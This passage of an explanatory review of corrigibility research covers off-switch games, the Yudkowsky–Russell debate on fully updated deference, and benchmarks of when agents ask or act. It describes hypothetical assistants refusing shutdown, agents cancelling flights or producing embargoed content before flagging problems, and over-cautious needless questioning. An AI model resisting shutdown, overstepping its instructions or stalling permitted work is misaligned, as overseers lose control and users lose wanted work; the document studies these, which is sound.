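The 0.9 comes from a strategy in which the human orders the safe action and then, if the assistant takes the risky one anyway, orders it to shut down. A sound assistant obeys the first order and earns 1, while a faulty one ignores it, reaches the switch and earns 0. The strategy fails if the assistant knows about the hard-coding and can avoid the switch, because a faulty assistant expects to lose up to 54 by being near it.

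Rewarding an assistant for shutting down gives the wrong incentive to one that works properly, since it would choose the reward over doing its job. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) advocates making a quick and graceful shutdown the top objective, with a secondary objective in case the system fails to shut down. It also describes how a system trained earlier to complete every objective it receives could put off the shutdown until it has achieved the secondary one, possibly by making major changes in the world.

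Compensation is meant to remove the assistant's incentive either to seek or to avoid shutdown. If the assistant shuts down, it receives the value it would have expected from carrying on. But then a trivial gain or loss can decide what it does. For instance, if it could put the switch's hardware to some other use, it would gain slightly by avoiding the switch. If it is made exactly indifferent, its choice is undefined. The human could break the ties, but the assistant would then defer to her wherever shutdown was possible, which Carey thinks defeats the purpose of giving it autonomy.

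Carey chose the numbers to make the failure vivid, so they don't indicate how often it would happen. The more general claim is that a wrong prior or discount rate could do the same damage as a flipped sign. People want an off switch that works when everything else has failed, but under the uncertainty argument, the switch depends on much of the rest of the system working.

### Missing features and obedience

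*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a less dramatic error. In its simulations, a human orders one of ten actions in each round. The robot estimates her reward, a weighted sum of ten features, from all her orders so far. It then takes whichever action looks best, so it may disobey. The paper measures success by the autonomy advantage, which is how much more reward the robot earns than it would by always obeying.

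When the robot's model has the right features, the advantage is positive whenever the human makes mistakes. It eventually reaches the maximum possible gain from correcting those mistakes, and by then the robot obeys only the orders that are best for her. When Milli and colleagues removed some of the features, the robot disobeyed more than it should have, and the advantage could turn negative, in which case the robot would have served her better by obeying. When they added irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more than it would have with the true model, and the advantage stayed positive and still reached its maximum.

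An example from the calendar suggests why. Suppose the assistant describes meetings only by their length and tries to learn how much the user likes or dislikes an hour of them. The best plan is to keep all eight meetings if she likes them and drop all eight if she dislikes them. She orders it to keep only the client call. Unless she is exactly indifferent to meetings, no candidate reward makes this the best plan, so the assistant treats the order as a slip. Adding another feature, even an irrelevant one such as the colour of the calendar entry, might let it find a reward that fits her order, which would give it less reason to overrule her.

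The robot's estimation method also mattered. A robot that picks the reward under which the human's orders are most likely (the maximum likelihood estimate) obeys the first order if any other reward-estimating robot would. It also acts the same whether or not it has the right idea of how often the human errs. The theoretically optimal robot, which averages over its whole belief about the reward, has neither property. These results come from simulated humans whose mistakes were noisily rational and from rounds that did not affect one another, so they are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

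### A user whose actions cannot correct the robot

A human may be unable to correct a robot even if the true goal is among those the robot considers possible. In the block-building game in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, by Elle Lazarski and Jaime Fernández Fisac, two blocks are already stacked. The human places the third block and the robot places the fourth. One target shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, while the other needs one at the side and one on top.

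Suppose that she wants both at the side. She puts hers there, but so might someone who wanted the other shape. The robot assumes that she ignores its presence, and in that case a person who wanted the other shape would be equally likely to start at the side or on top. Her move is therefore only twice as likely under the true goal, and the robot's probability for that goal rises from b to

2b / (1 + b)

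If b is 0.3, the robot ends up giving the shape she wants a probability of only 0.46, so it still favours the other shape and puts the last block on top. Putting her own block on top instead would spoil the shape she wants. Once the robot gives the wrong shape a probability above two thirds, nothing she can do will get her the right one, however rational the robot assumes she is.

To fix this, Lazarski and Fisac propose that the robot treat the user's first move as a signal. A user who wanted the other shape and knew how the robot learns would start with the block on top, because that leaves no doubt, so a first block at the side must mean that she wants both at the side. If the user is rational, the robot becomes almost certain of the right shape, as long as it initially gave that shape a probability above 0. Their proof covers games in which the human loses nothing by signalling a goal.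 A user who doesn't know the convention could start at the side while wanting the other shape, and the robot would confidently finish the wrong one. Lazarski and Fisac argue that the method is still an improvement, because it makes the robot respond more strongly to what people do.

### When the assistant has finished learning

Uncertainty can also run out. Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) raise this as an objection to the whole approach, under the name of the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the objection and prints an exchange about it between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, who founded the Berkeley centre, CHAI, that promotes assistance games. The argument has five premises:

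1. The assistant has a fixed rule for turning what it observes into a belief about what people want.
2. It keeps learning until further evidence is no longer worth the cost, and then acts on the average of the candidates that remain.
3. The belief it ends up with is wrong, and people would hate the outcome that scores best under it.
4. It can gather the evidence without letting anyone shut it down.
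5. It can foresee all of this from the start.

The first three premises imply that the assistant's deference is temporary and that what comes afterwards is bad. The last two give the assistant a reason to resist shutdown now, while it is still unsure.

Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with an assistant that thinks people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples, with equal probability. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer reaches for the off switch, so it rules out blue. Guessing between the other two would achieve half of the possible value on average. Suppose people would achieve 60% on their own if it shut down (an invented figure). Shutting down is then better than guessing, which is the usual argument for deference. But the assistant expects to achieve nearly 100% if it stays on, finds out which of the two is right and makes that. It therefore refuses to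 shut down and fills the world with red paperclips or yellow staples, though people wanted neither.

The fourth premise applies only to an assistant that can resist its users and do well without them, which a calendar assistant cannot. The third premise is easier to believe. *Corrigibility Transformation* gives the example of an AI with the goal of writing replies that users approve of. After release, its developers discover that this goal has made it sycophantic. More data on what users approve of would not have corrected the error, because approval was the wrong thing to learn.

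### Is the assistant right to refuse?

Suppose the true reward is among the assistant's candidates and the assistant reasons well. It then refuses to shut down only when it correctly expects to do better for the user than she would do without it, so shutting it down would leave her worse off by her own standards. If it is wrong, either its candidates leave out the true reward or its reasoning is faulty. Both problems are serious, but they would also harm an assistant that had never been uncertain. On this account, the objection is about bad priors and the difficulty of keeping a system's beliefs accurate when developers mostly select for getting things done.

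Russell defends assistance games along similar lines. He says the paperclip story needs a prior that nobody should use, one that gives every other human preference a probability of zero. Even if the prior excluded the true reward, he adds, it might include one so close that maximising it would give people 99.9% of what they could have had, which would probably be much better than anything they could achieve unaided.

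That last reply assumes a lot, because it measures the difference by the final outcome. Hadfield-Menell's result on incomplete proxies shows that two reward functions can agree about nearly everything and still disagree badly about the one outcome an optimiser picks. Yudkowsky holds that every learning rule anyone can now write down would end with an average far from human values, so maximising it would destroy everything people care about.

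Russell and Yudkowsky also disagree about what a cautious assistant does in the meantime. Russell treats "do nothing and keep observing" as another action the assistant can propose. If waiting is sure to be harmless, nobody has a reason to object. If it might do harm, for example by using up scarce resources or blocking a railway line, the assistant has a reason to ask first. Yudkowsky replies that the assistant will stop asking once it expects no more useful evidence, even if it is still uncertain, and that it will protect itself beforehand if it foresees that point.

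But if the prior is to blame, the learning rule has to give the right answer in the limit, after the assistant has seen all the evidence it can get. Many researchers became interested in corrigibility because they doubted that anyone could write such a rule and wanted some protection if it was wrong. Reward uncertainty does not provide that protection in the limit. It may still help for a long time if the limit is far away, or if models of human behaviour improve as quickly as the assistants that use them. A designer who did have a reliable rule could also use it more safely by learning the preferences first, inspecting them, and only then building a powerful system that acts on them.

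Russell sees the search for a rule for learning human preferences as progress in itself. Nobody can guess the square root of a trillion-digit number, but people can write an algorithm for finding it and prove that the algorithm is correct. Yudkowsky agrees that such a rule is almost certainly simpler than the preferences themselves, but he denies that having one makes an assistant any more willing to shut down.

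### Should deference end?

Some people don't think an assistant should keep deferring to its user once it knows what she wants. In *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant does not find fully updated deference a very compelling problem. If a user has wanted to take every client call for ten years and hits "stop" by accident as the assistant connects one, she would presumably still want the call. An assistant with a long future also has good reason to learn thoroughly before it acts. If it expected to work for a billion years, working on one question for a thousand years would take up only a millionth of that time.

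*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) gives a reason deference might last longer than this. A request to shut down is a credible signal that carrying on could be very bad, and an agent that cares about people's preferences will probably care whether it evades their orders. If the user values being obeyed, an assistant that knows her preferences perfectly will take that into account. But this helps only if the assistant's model can represent a preference for being obeyed, and that feature could be missing too.

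Astral Codex Ten declines to judge the dispute but says it turns on whether an assistant could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct. Yudkowsky's argument works if this could happen, and Russell's works if it couldn't. The simulations support Yudkowsky on this narrow point. When the candidate models of human preferences were inadequate, Milli and colleagues' robot was too ready to disobey and Mindermann and colleagues' system was too confident. These results show that an assistant's confidence alone is poor evidence that it no longer needs correcting, so someone would have to check its model in another way before it could safely stop deferring. They don't show that a capable assistant would resist its users.

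### Giving the assistant more candidates

The most direct repair is to widen the prior so that it is more likely to include the true reward. Milli and colleagues recommend erring on the side of too many features, since the extra ones did little harm in their simulations. A wider prior requires more computation, so designers will have to approximate the Bayesian reasoning, and Carey points out that these approximations can contain errors. A wider prior also helps only with mistakes that the designer thought to make adjustable. For example, adding features would not by itself correct a flipped sign.

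A cruder measure is to set a floor of, say, 0.06 on the probability the assistant gives the bad case. It would then always ask on Friday, which leaves the user better off by 5 if the true probability is 0.3. If the true probability is 0.01, asking gains her 0.2 and loses her 1, a net loss of 0.8. With these numbers, the floor helps on balance only if more than about 14% of the cases in which the assistant feels sure are really like Friday.

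### Noticing that nothing fits

The assistant could check whether any of its candidate goals explains what the user does, which Bayes' rule alone does not do. Suppose she starts dragging her Friday meetings to Thursday, which would happen with probability 0.01 if she wanted a free day and 0.02 if she meant only the routine meetings. The assistant lowers the probability of a free day from 0.7 to 0.54, as it would after any other mild evidence. But her behavior is so unlikely under both goals that she may want something else.

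Milli and colleagues built a test of this kind. The robot obeys the first ten orders unconditionally. For each one, it estimates the reward from that order alone and checks whether it would have chosen the same action. A robot with the right features nearly always would, because most orders are the best action under some candidate reward. If it often wouldn't, the robot treats its model as wrong and obeys from then on. In the simulations, this robot got more reward than the ordinary one when features were missing and did just as well when none were. However, it can't correct the human's mistakes during the first ten rounds, or afterward if it fails the test.

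The test detects only errors that make the human hard to predict. Carey imagines an assistant that represents a good action and a bad one as the same action. It watches the human repeatedly choose the good one, predicts her perfectly, and passes the test. It then takes over and performs the bad one every time. If the good action was shutting down, the assistant will permanently ignore shutdown orders while its model appears to fit.

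### A duty to stop

The remaining option is to make the assistant stop when told to, whatever it believes. Nayebi (2026) presents corrigibility as a more neutral target than all of human value. Carey wants a module that watches for shutdown commands and can override everything else. It should be small enough for people to verify its code. The assistant must have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and a small incentive to keep it, even if the assistant's reward function, prior or set of actions is wrong. Carey thinks such a system is feasible within the assistance-game framework but does not construct one.

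*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) places its deference terms within a set of five separate objectives instead of a single combined reward. Agrawal and colleagues call such objectives lexicographic, meaning that a higher one always takes priority over those below it. No amount of confidence in the task reward can then outweigh an order to stop. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes another method, which is to build agents that behave as if nobody will ever shut them down or change their software. Some common learning algorithms, such as Q-learning, already behave this way because they assume that they will always act optimally in future. Such an agent has no reason to resist shutdown, but it also has no reason to keep the off switch working.

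An assistant that always stops when told to will also stop when the user is mistaken. If she wrongly halts one good Friday plan in ten, she loses 0.7 on average, much less than the 5 she lost to overconfidence. The loss grows with her error rate and the value of the plans. Milli and colleagues think that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience while their models are unreliable.

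A duty to stop when told also gives the assistant no reason to ask first. An assistant that gave the bad case zero probability would obey her veto at once, but it would still start cancelling meetings without telling her. If it cancelled a client meeting at three in the morning, the client would have read the message by the time she found out at breakfast.

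## Deciding when to check in and what to ask

The assistant could avoid that surprise by asking before it cancels anything. As the off-switch game showed, asking never lowers the expected value of a plan if the question has no downside of its own and the user makes no mistakes. In practice questions do have downsides, so the assistant has to decide which ones are worth asking. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) state the usual rule that an ideal agent asks when the expected value of the information outweighs the downsides of getting it. They count three downsides: the interruption, the delay, and the trust that an agent loses by asking too much.

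### The value of an answer

Before it asks, the assistant can imagine each reply y that the user might give, find the best action a for that reply, and average the results according to how likely each reply is. If asking costs c, it should ask when

E[ max over a of E[U(a) | y] ] − c > max over a of E[U(a)]

The right-hand side is the value of deciding now. The value of information is how much an answer raises the expected value, before subtracting c.

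Let p be the probability that the user wants Friday free. As before, declining all eight meetings is worth +10 if she does and −20 if she doesn't, while keeping only the client call is worth +6 if she does and +8 if she doesn't. If the assistant asks and she answers truthfully, it can pick the better plan in either case.

| p | Best plan without asking | Its value | Value after an answer | Value of information |
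|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Keep the call | 7.6 | 8.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | Keep the call | 7.0 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | Keep the call | 6.6 | 9.4 | 2.8 |
| 0.875 | Either | 6.25 | 9.75 | 3.5 |
| 0.98 | Decline everything | 9.4 | 9.96 | 0.56 |

If the interruption counts as a loss of 1 for her, the assistant should ask when p is between 0.25 and about 0.96. Her answer is most useful at 0.875, even though the assistant is most unsure of her wishes at 0.5. At 0.875, keeping the call is usually the wrong choice, but wrongly cancelling it would be so much worse than wrongly keeping it that the two choices are equally good on average.

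### Act, clarify or relax

A question has no value if the same action is best under every candidate reward, as with the seven routine meetings, however unsure the assistant is about the user's preferences.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, turn this into an exact rule that needs no probabilities. For each way of filling in what the user left open, they list the actions that would be acceptable. The assistant then compares the lists:

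- If some action appears on every list, it takes that action.
- If every list contains something but no action appears on all of them, it asks the question that would tell the lists apart.
- If no action satisfies the user's constraints, it proposes the cheapest change to them that she permits, together with an action that would then work. Li and colleagues call this relaxing.

In one of their cases, a group is choosing an apartment but hasn't decided which of two preferences matters more. If the same apartment comes out best either way, the assistant can choose it without asking. If the best apartment depends on which preference matters more, the assistant has to ask. If no apartment meets both the budget and the limit on commuting, more information about preferences won't help. The assistant should then suggest, for example, a slightly longer commute and name an apartment that would then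 qualify.

The rule ignores how likely each possibility is and how much a mistake would matter. In the Friday example, no plan is best under both readings of the request, so the assistant would ask even at p = 0.98, where an answer is worth only 0.56. This is useful if nobody trusts the probabilities. The overconfident assistant that gave the bad case a 2% chance would have asked under this rule, and the client call would have stayed on the calendar. But the rule depends heavily on which possibilities count. The assistant would ask constantly if the list included every conceivable reading of "clear my Friday", because hardly any action would be acceptable under all of them. With too few readings, it would confidently do something the user hates.

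### Choosing the question

An assistant with several possible questions can apply the same calculation to each. Suppose it is also unsure whether the user wants short cancellation notes or longer, apologetic ones. It thinks the two are equally likely, and that the wrong kind would be worth 0.4 less to her than the right kind. Asking about the notes has an expected gain of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, compared with 2.8 for asking about the client call.

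Information gain, which Mindermann and colleagues used to pick questions for reward designers, would reverse this ranking. An answer about the notes removes 1 bit of uncertainty, the amount in a fair coin toss. An answer about the client call removes only about 0.88 bits, because the assistant already considers one reading more likely. Information gain is easier to compute because it doesn't require a value for each outcome, but it can favour questions whose answers make little difference to the user.

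The value of a question also depends on whether a mistake is reversible. If the user could reinstate the client call on Friday morning at a loss of 2, declining everything would be worth 8 − 2 = 6 in the bad case instead of −20. The plan would then be worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8 on average, and an answer would add only 0.6. That is less than the 1 lost by interrupting her, so the assistant should go ahead and let her correct any mistake. If the cancellation is final, an answer adds 2.8, so the assistant should ask.

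It doesn't have to ask before it starts, only before the step that it can't take back.

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that agents sometimes act before raising a problem with their instructions. In one task, the user wants the agent to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure, but the rebooking instructions contradict each other. Seven of the 17 language models tested cancelled the flight before pointing out the contradiction, which would have left the user with neither the old reservation nor a new one.

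The agents also didn't become noticeably more careful when their actions had consequences. They correctly held back 58.5% of the time on tasks that involved changing something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and 61.8% of the time on tasks that only called for a report.

### How often to update the objective

Some assistants work towards the same objective for months, so they also need to know how long they can go before checking it with the user. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) shows that optimising an incomplete objective can harm the user without limit, and that she can do better by updating the objective over time.

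An invented example shows what this can achieve. A user has 10 hours a week to divide between quiet work and clients. The value of her week is ln q + ln k, where q is hours of quiet work and k is hours with clients, so each extra hour of either adds less than the one before. She tells the assistant only that she wants more quiet work. The assistant starts with 2 hours of quiet work and 8 hours with clients, and moves one hour from clients to quiet work each week.

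This helps her at first, raising the value from 2.8 to 3.2 after three weeks, when the hours are evenly split. After six weeks the value is back to 2.8, and it falls without limit as the eighth week approaches and client time runs out. If the assistant checks in after three weeks, she can tell it to stop at the best point, and a check-in any time within six leaves her no worse off than at the start, even though nobody wrote down a complete objective.

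This works only if she notices that client time is falling, even though this is not in the assistant's objective. A progress report that covers only quiet work would not help her notice. She must also be able to change the objective or stop the assistant, and the damage between check-ins has to be small or reversible, because new instructions won't bring back a client who has left. The right interval depends on the assistant's speed. If it moved an hour every day instead of every week, the six weeks would shrink to six days. A more capable assistant would therefore have to check in more often or work more slowly.

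### Failing to notice the gap

Pu and colleagues tested whether language-model agents ask for missing information when they should. They took long tasks from three existing benchmarks, which cover tool use, code repair and office work in a simulated company. A language model deleted one or two pieces of information from each task's instructions, such as which file to use. The researchers then ran agents on the shortened tasks to find out which deletions made the agents fail, and kept 285 versions. Agents could question a simulated user, which knew the missing details and answered only questions about them.

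Claude Opus 4.5 solved 47% of the 100 tool-use tasks when it couldn't ask questions and 78% when it could. A task counted as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. Tasks were included only if the model had solved their original versions, so the missing information lowered its score by 53 points, and asking questions recovered 31 of them.

Agents can't recover information that they don't ask for. Gemini 3 Flash asked something in half of its attempts at the tool-use tasks and in none of its attempts at code repair. When agents did ask, a judging model classed 21% to 31% of their attempts as asking too little, depending on the agent. The average was 26% across these attempts and 48% among those that failed. Vague wording could be worse than an omission, because a phrase like "the file" often led agents to assume confidently that they knew which file the user meant, while a missing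 phrase sometimes prompted them to ask.

*AGENTABSTAIN* covers more kinds of problem, including contradictory instructions, broken tools and risks that emerge only during the work. Liu and colleagues used an automated system to generate 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The tasks in each pair differ in a single detail, so that the agent should act in one and refuse or ask for clarification in the other. An agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores 0%, and one that chooses at random has an expected score of at most 25%.

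The best of the 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and the average was 45.7%. Models did the right thing on 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out and on 59.1% of those they should not have. Being better at one did not make a model better at the other. The newest models tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, already have successors, so these scores may understate what current agents can do.

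When the problem came to light only during the work, 74% of the agents' failures happened after a tool had already returned evidence of it, so most of these failures don't seem to come from a lack of information. In one run, GPT-5.4 repeated a label marking a document as confidential and embargoed, then produced the protected content. In 17.8% of all the runs where agents should have held back, they took no harmful action but also didn't explain the problem, so the user wouldn't know she had a decision to make.

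### Asking needlessly

Other agents ask too many questions. In the study by Pu and colleagues, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 97% of its attempts at the tool-use tasks. Its success rate rose by 32 points, as much as Claude Sonnet 4.5's, but it gained only 0.07 points per question, compared with 0.17 for Sonnet. Frequent questions were worthwhile in code repair, where GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of its attempts and gained 22 points, while Sonnet asked in 11% and gained nothing.

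Pu and colleagues also varied how the prompt described the user to Sonnet. When the user was a busy executive, to be interrupted only if the agent would otherwise get something wrong, Sonnet asked 124 questions over 300 attempts, which raised its average progress on the tasks by 16.7 points. When the user was waiting to help, Sonnet asked 266 questions and gained 25.6 points. The gain was therefore about 0.13 points per question for the first 124 and 0.06 for the other 142. Whether those extra questions are worthwhile depends on how much they burden the user. Pu and colleagues measured the benefit of questions but did not weigh it against the user's time, and their simulated user never got tired of answering.

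In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, Li and colleagues tested newer models on 4,320 problems they wrote about apartments, meetings, allocating objects and matching partners. The problems came in pairs with the same kind of gap, but only one problem in each pair required a question or a change to the constraints. A program worked out the correct decision for each problem. GPT-6 Astra decided correctly 92.6% of the time. It made 303 of its 321 errors on problems where it could simply have acted, an error rate of 14% on those problems compared with less than 1% on the rest. Claude Sonnet 5 made 468 of its 551 errors on problems where it could have acted.

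These results seem to contradict *AGENTABSTAIN*, where agents usually erred by going ahead. The newer models may be more cautious, but the tasks also differ. Li and colleagues state the whole problem in a short prompt that offers asking as an option, so the gap is easy to see and the hard part is deciding whether it matters. In *AGENTABSTAIN*, an agent may come across the problem in a tool's output halfway through a job. The same agent could easily ask too much on Li and colleagues' prompts yet too little in *AGENTABSTAIN*.

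More explicit instructions helped. When Li and colleagues specified exactly what a response should contain, GPT-6 Astra's success on both problems in a pair rose from 85.7% to 89.2%. It rose to 95.2% when they also told the model to give evidence, for example by listing the best action under each possible preference. This makes the model work through the comparison the rule depends on. When the instructions were already explicit, adding a general reminder about when to intervene reduced needless questions only slightly.

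### Asking badly

An agent can notice a gap that matters and still ask a poor question. Among attempts that included questions, the judging model in the *LHAW* study flagged problems with their quality in 45% of Gemini 3 Flash's and 97% of GPT-5.2's. The most common problem was combining several questions into one. Users can easily answer one part and overlook another, though a busy user might still prefer one long message to three interruptions.

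"Should I cancel Friday's client call too?" is a good question because the assistant will know what to do whether the user says yes or no. "Is there anything I should know about Friday?" leaves the user to work out what the assistant is unsure about. She may say no because she doesn't know it is about to cancel the call.

Li and colleagues checked both the decision behind each response and its content. GPT-6 Astra's responses passed both checks 50.8% of the time with the original instructions and 94.4% with the more explicit ones. With the original instructions, it recognised all 720 impossible requests, but none of its proposed solutions passed because each left out the resulting action or put it in the wrong place. Those instructions had not made the required format clear, so these failures are poor evidence that the model couldn't propose a sensible change. They do suggest that developers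 should specify what a check-in has to contain.

### Separating two kinds of doubt

An agent shopping for a shirt may be unsure of its next step because the shop sells hundreds of similar shirts, or because the user never named a colour. In the first case it should search more carefully, and in the second it should ask the user. A single confidence score can't distinguish between these cases. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, therefore prompts the agent at each step to score its confidence in its action and, separately, how incomplete the request seems. If the incompleteness score is 0.5 or higher on a scale from 0 to 1, the agent has to ask for clarification.

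He tested this with five language models on simulated shopping and household tasks, half of which were missing details. Precision is the share of the agent's clarifying questions that came on incomplete tasks, and recall is the share of incomplete tasks on which it asked. Matsnev combined them into an F1 score, which is high only if both are high. Using two scores instead of one raised F1 for every model on the shopping tasks and for four of the five on the household tasks.

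The absolute results varied widely. On the household tasks, GPT-5.1 had a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.48, so it rarely asked needlessly but missed about half the gaps. On the shopping tasks, its precision was 0.27, compared with about 0.5 for asking at random, and its recall was 0.11. GLM-4.7 did much better on these tasks, with a precision of 0.69 and a recall of 0.83. The extra scoring also seemed to distract the agents a little. Across all the models and benchmarks, including those with no details removed, they completed 27.0% of tasks, compared with 28.6% when they reported only a single confidence score.

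GPT-5.1's stated confidence was consistently higher than its success rate, whichever prompt Matsnev used, and he reports the same bias in the other models. The scores may still help to rank the agent's steps, but an assistant can't treat them as probabilities in the ask-or-act formula. KnowNo (2023) had already addressed this problem for robots. It has a language model score several possible next steps and keeps those above a threshold. The threshold is set using example tasks, so that the remaining steps include a correct one with a chosen probability. If more than one step remains, the robot asks a person for help.

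A threshold on doubt still ignores how much a mistake would matter. An agent that asks whenever its doubt score reaches 0.5 will ask about a shirt's colour as readily as about cancelling a flight.

### Training models to ask

A more expensive approach is to train a model to ask good questions, which requires a way to score them. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, start from the expected information gain of a question Q:

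E[ H(G | x) − H(G | x, Q, A) ]

Here G is the user's goal, x is the conversation so far, A is her answer, and H is the remaining uncertainty about the goal. Computing this would require considering every possible goal and answer. But in training the researchers know the true goal, so they use a simpler reward. They measure how much the question and answer raise the probability a language model assigns to a description of that goal. The reward is zero if the model asks nothing, and negative if the exchange makes the description less likely.

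Deng and colleagues used this reward to train a small model that watches another agent and steps in with questions. The training examples came from a simulated shop's customer service. The simulated user revealed details only in response to specific questions, because a more forthcoming one would have rewarded vague questions too. They then tested the model with five different agents on 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. The average success rate rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, with about 1.2 questions per task. A larger model without this training asked 2.6 questions per task and lowered the rate slightly, to 23.0%.

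The gain is modest, partly because missing information was not the agents' main problem. One agent succeeded on only 18% of tasks even when it received the user's full goal at the start, and on 17.8% when it worked with the trained questioner. As Deng and colleagues raised the maximum number of questions, success rose from about 15% to more than 21%, but then levelled off or fell. They suspect that long exchanges distract the agent, in which case a needless question can harm the task as well as annoy the user.

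In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) use separate rewards for the decision to ask and for the question itself. They score a question by how much the user's reply raises the probability that a fixed copy of the model assigns to the correct final answer. This is closer to the value of information than Deng and colleagues' reward, because it ignores details of the goal that don't affect the answer. To teach the model when to ask, they add 0.3 to its reward if it asks about an ambiguous query, and subtract 0.3 if it answers an ambiguous query without asking or asks about a clear one. When they removed the reward for useful questions, the answers that followed a question got worse. When they removed the reward for asking at the right time, the model asked about far fewer ambiguous queries.

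On questions about financial tables, their 7-billion-parameter model asked for clarification on 87% of the ambiguous queries and 26% of the clear ones. The same base model, when only prompted to choose between asking and answering, asked on 33% of the ambiguous queries and 41% of the clear ones. Prompting it to ask every time led to worse answers than prompting it never to ask.

Even the trained model would ask many needless questions, because only 16% of the queries in this dataset are ambiguous. Out of 1,000 queries, it would ask for clarification on roughly 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 of the 840 clear ones, so about 60% of its questions would be unnecessary. The 0.3 penalty for asking is the same for every clear query and doesn't reflect how much an interruption would inconvenience a particular user. Both training methods also require examples in which somebody already knows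 what the user wanted.

### Learning when to ask without modelling preferences

An agent might learn when to ask without estimating anyone's preferences. *The Oversight Game* adds a simple control layer to an agent whose own behaviour stays fixed. At each step, the layer either lets the agent act or asks the human, while the human chooses whether to trust it or oversee it. She can replace the action or shut the agent down only if the layer asks and she has chosen to oversee. The layer and the human both learn from experience which choices lead to good results, so the layer doesn't need to infer what she wants.

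If the layer benefits from letting the agent act alone more often, the human is guaranteed to be no worse off, provided that two conditions hold. Asking must be a burden for the agent, and a single shared function must give exactly how much either player gains by changing policy. The designer has to set the game's rewards and penalties so that both conditions are met.

In a demonstration on a grid, the fixed agent had learned a route that later turned out to cross lava. The simulated human did not know where the agent was going, and when she intervened, she chose at random among the moves that avoided the lava. After training, the layer asked near the lava, she oversaw the agent there, and the agent reached its target without touching lava. A second experiment used language models with 30 billion parameters for both roles and gave the agent incomplete instructions that could lead to harm,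 such as letting the wrong guests use a smart lock. Training reduced the number of safety violations.

This avoids having to choose the right candidate rewards, but the layer learns only when to ask for oversight, so it has no basis for choosing between a question about the client call and one about the cancellation notes. The designer also has to decide what counts as a violation and how heavily to penalise it. If the penalties cover lava but not lost clients, the layer will learn to ask about lava but will let the agent cancel the call.

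## What approval prompts ask of users

When the assistant asks about the client call, the user may be halfway through other work. Her answer helps only if she reads the question, understands what the assistant is about to do and could realistically refuse. If she approves whatever it proposes, like the always-approving user in the off-switch game, her answer doesn't depend on how good the plan is, and the assistant might as well have acted without asking.

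Approval fatigue sets in when people have seen so many prompts that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. The term appears in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post about the company's coding agent. By default, Claude Code asks before it runs a command or modifies a file, so users have to answer many prompts.

Users who tire of approval prompts and start skimming them can be acting reasonably. If checking a prompt properly takes 30 seconds and a harmful action takes two hours to repair, checking saves time only when more than one prompt in 240 is harmful. A user whose agent proposes harmful actions less often than that has a fair reason to skim, especially as the agent improves. She would still want to catch a request to delete a database, but that prompt may look much like the others.

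### What an unread "yes" does

On Friday, the assistant can ask the user to approve either cancelling the client call along with everything else or keeping the call. Suppose she reads the prompt with probability r and otherwise approves it without reading. If she reads it, she gets the better plan for whichever Friday she wants, which is worth 9.4 on average; otherwise she gets whatever the assistant proposed.

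| Chance that she reads the prompt | "Decline all eight meetings, including the client call?" | "Decline the seven routine meetings and keep the client call?" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| 0.5 | 5.2 | 8.0 |
| 0.1 | 1.84 | 6.88 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 6.6 |

Keeping the call without asking is also worth 6.6. So if she reads only half of her prompts, proposing the full cancellation is worse than not asking, even before counting the interruption. The second wording is much safer because approving it without reading does little harm. If the interruption counts as a loss of 1, asking that way is worthwhile as long as she reads more than about 36% of her prompts.

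An unread approval can also mislead the assistant later. Suppose she approves the full cancellation, and the assistant assumes that she reads 95% of prompts and refuses any bad plan she reads. By Bayes' rule, its estimate of the probability that she wants the whole day free rises from 0.7 to about 0.98. If it expects "clear my Friday" to mean the same thing next week, it will then act without asking under the ask-or-act rule. But if she never reads prompts, her approval was not evidence of what she wants, and the estimate should have stayed at 0.7.

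Even a careful user may not understand what she is approving. A coding agent might write a script and then ask to run it, with a prompt that shows little more than the file's name. She would have to open the file to find out what the script does. She may also have no practical way to refuse, for example if refusing would stop a job she needs finished by noon.

### What Claude Code's users do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people supervise agents outside the laboratory. It draws on Claude Code sessions and 998,481 tool calls made through Anthropic's public interface for developers, from late 2025 and early 2026. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as running code or sending a message.

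Claude Code's users can turn on full auto-approve, which lets the agent work without asking for permission. Users with fewer than 50 sessions behind them did this about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more. Users with around 10 sessions did so in 5% of turns, and more experienced ones in around 9%. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted.)

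Anthropic explains this as people changing how they supervise as they gain experience. A new user approves each action beforehand, so they rarely have to step in, while an experienced user lets the agent run and stops it when something looks wrong. This is plausible, though the product's settings probably contribute. Manual approval is the default, so some of the rise in auto-approval may come from people finding the setting they prefer.

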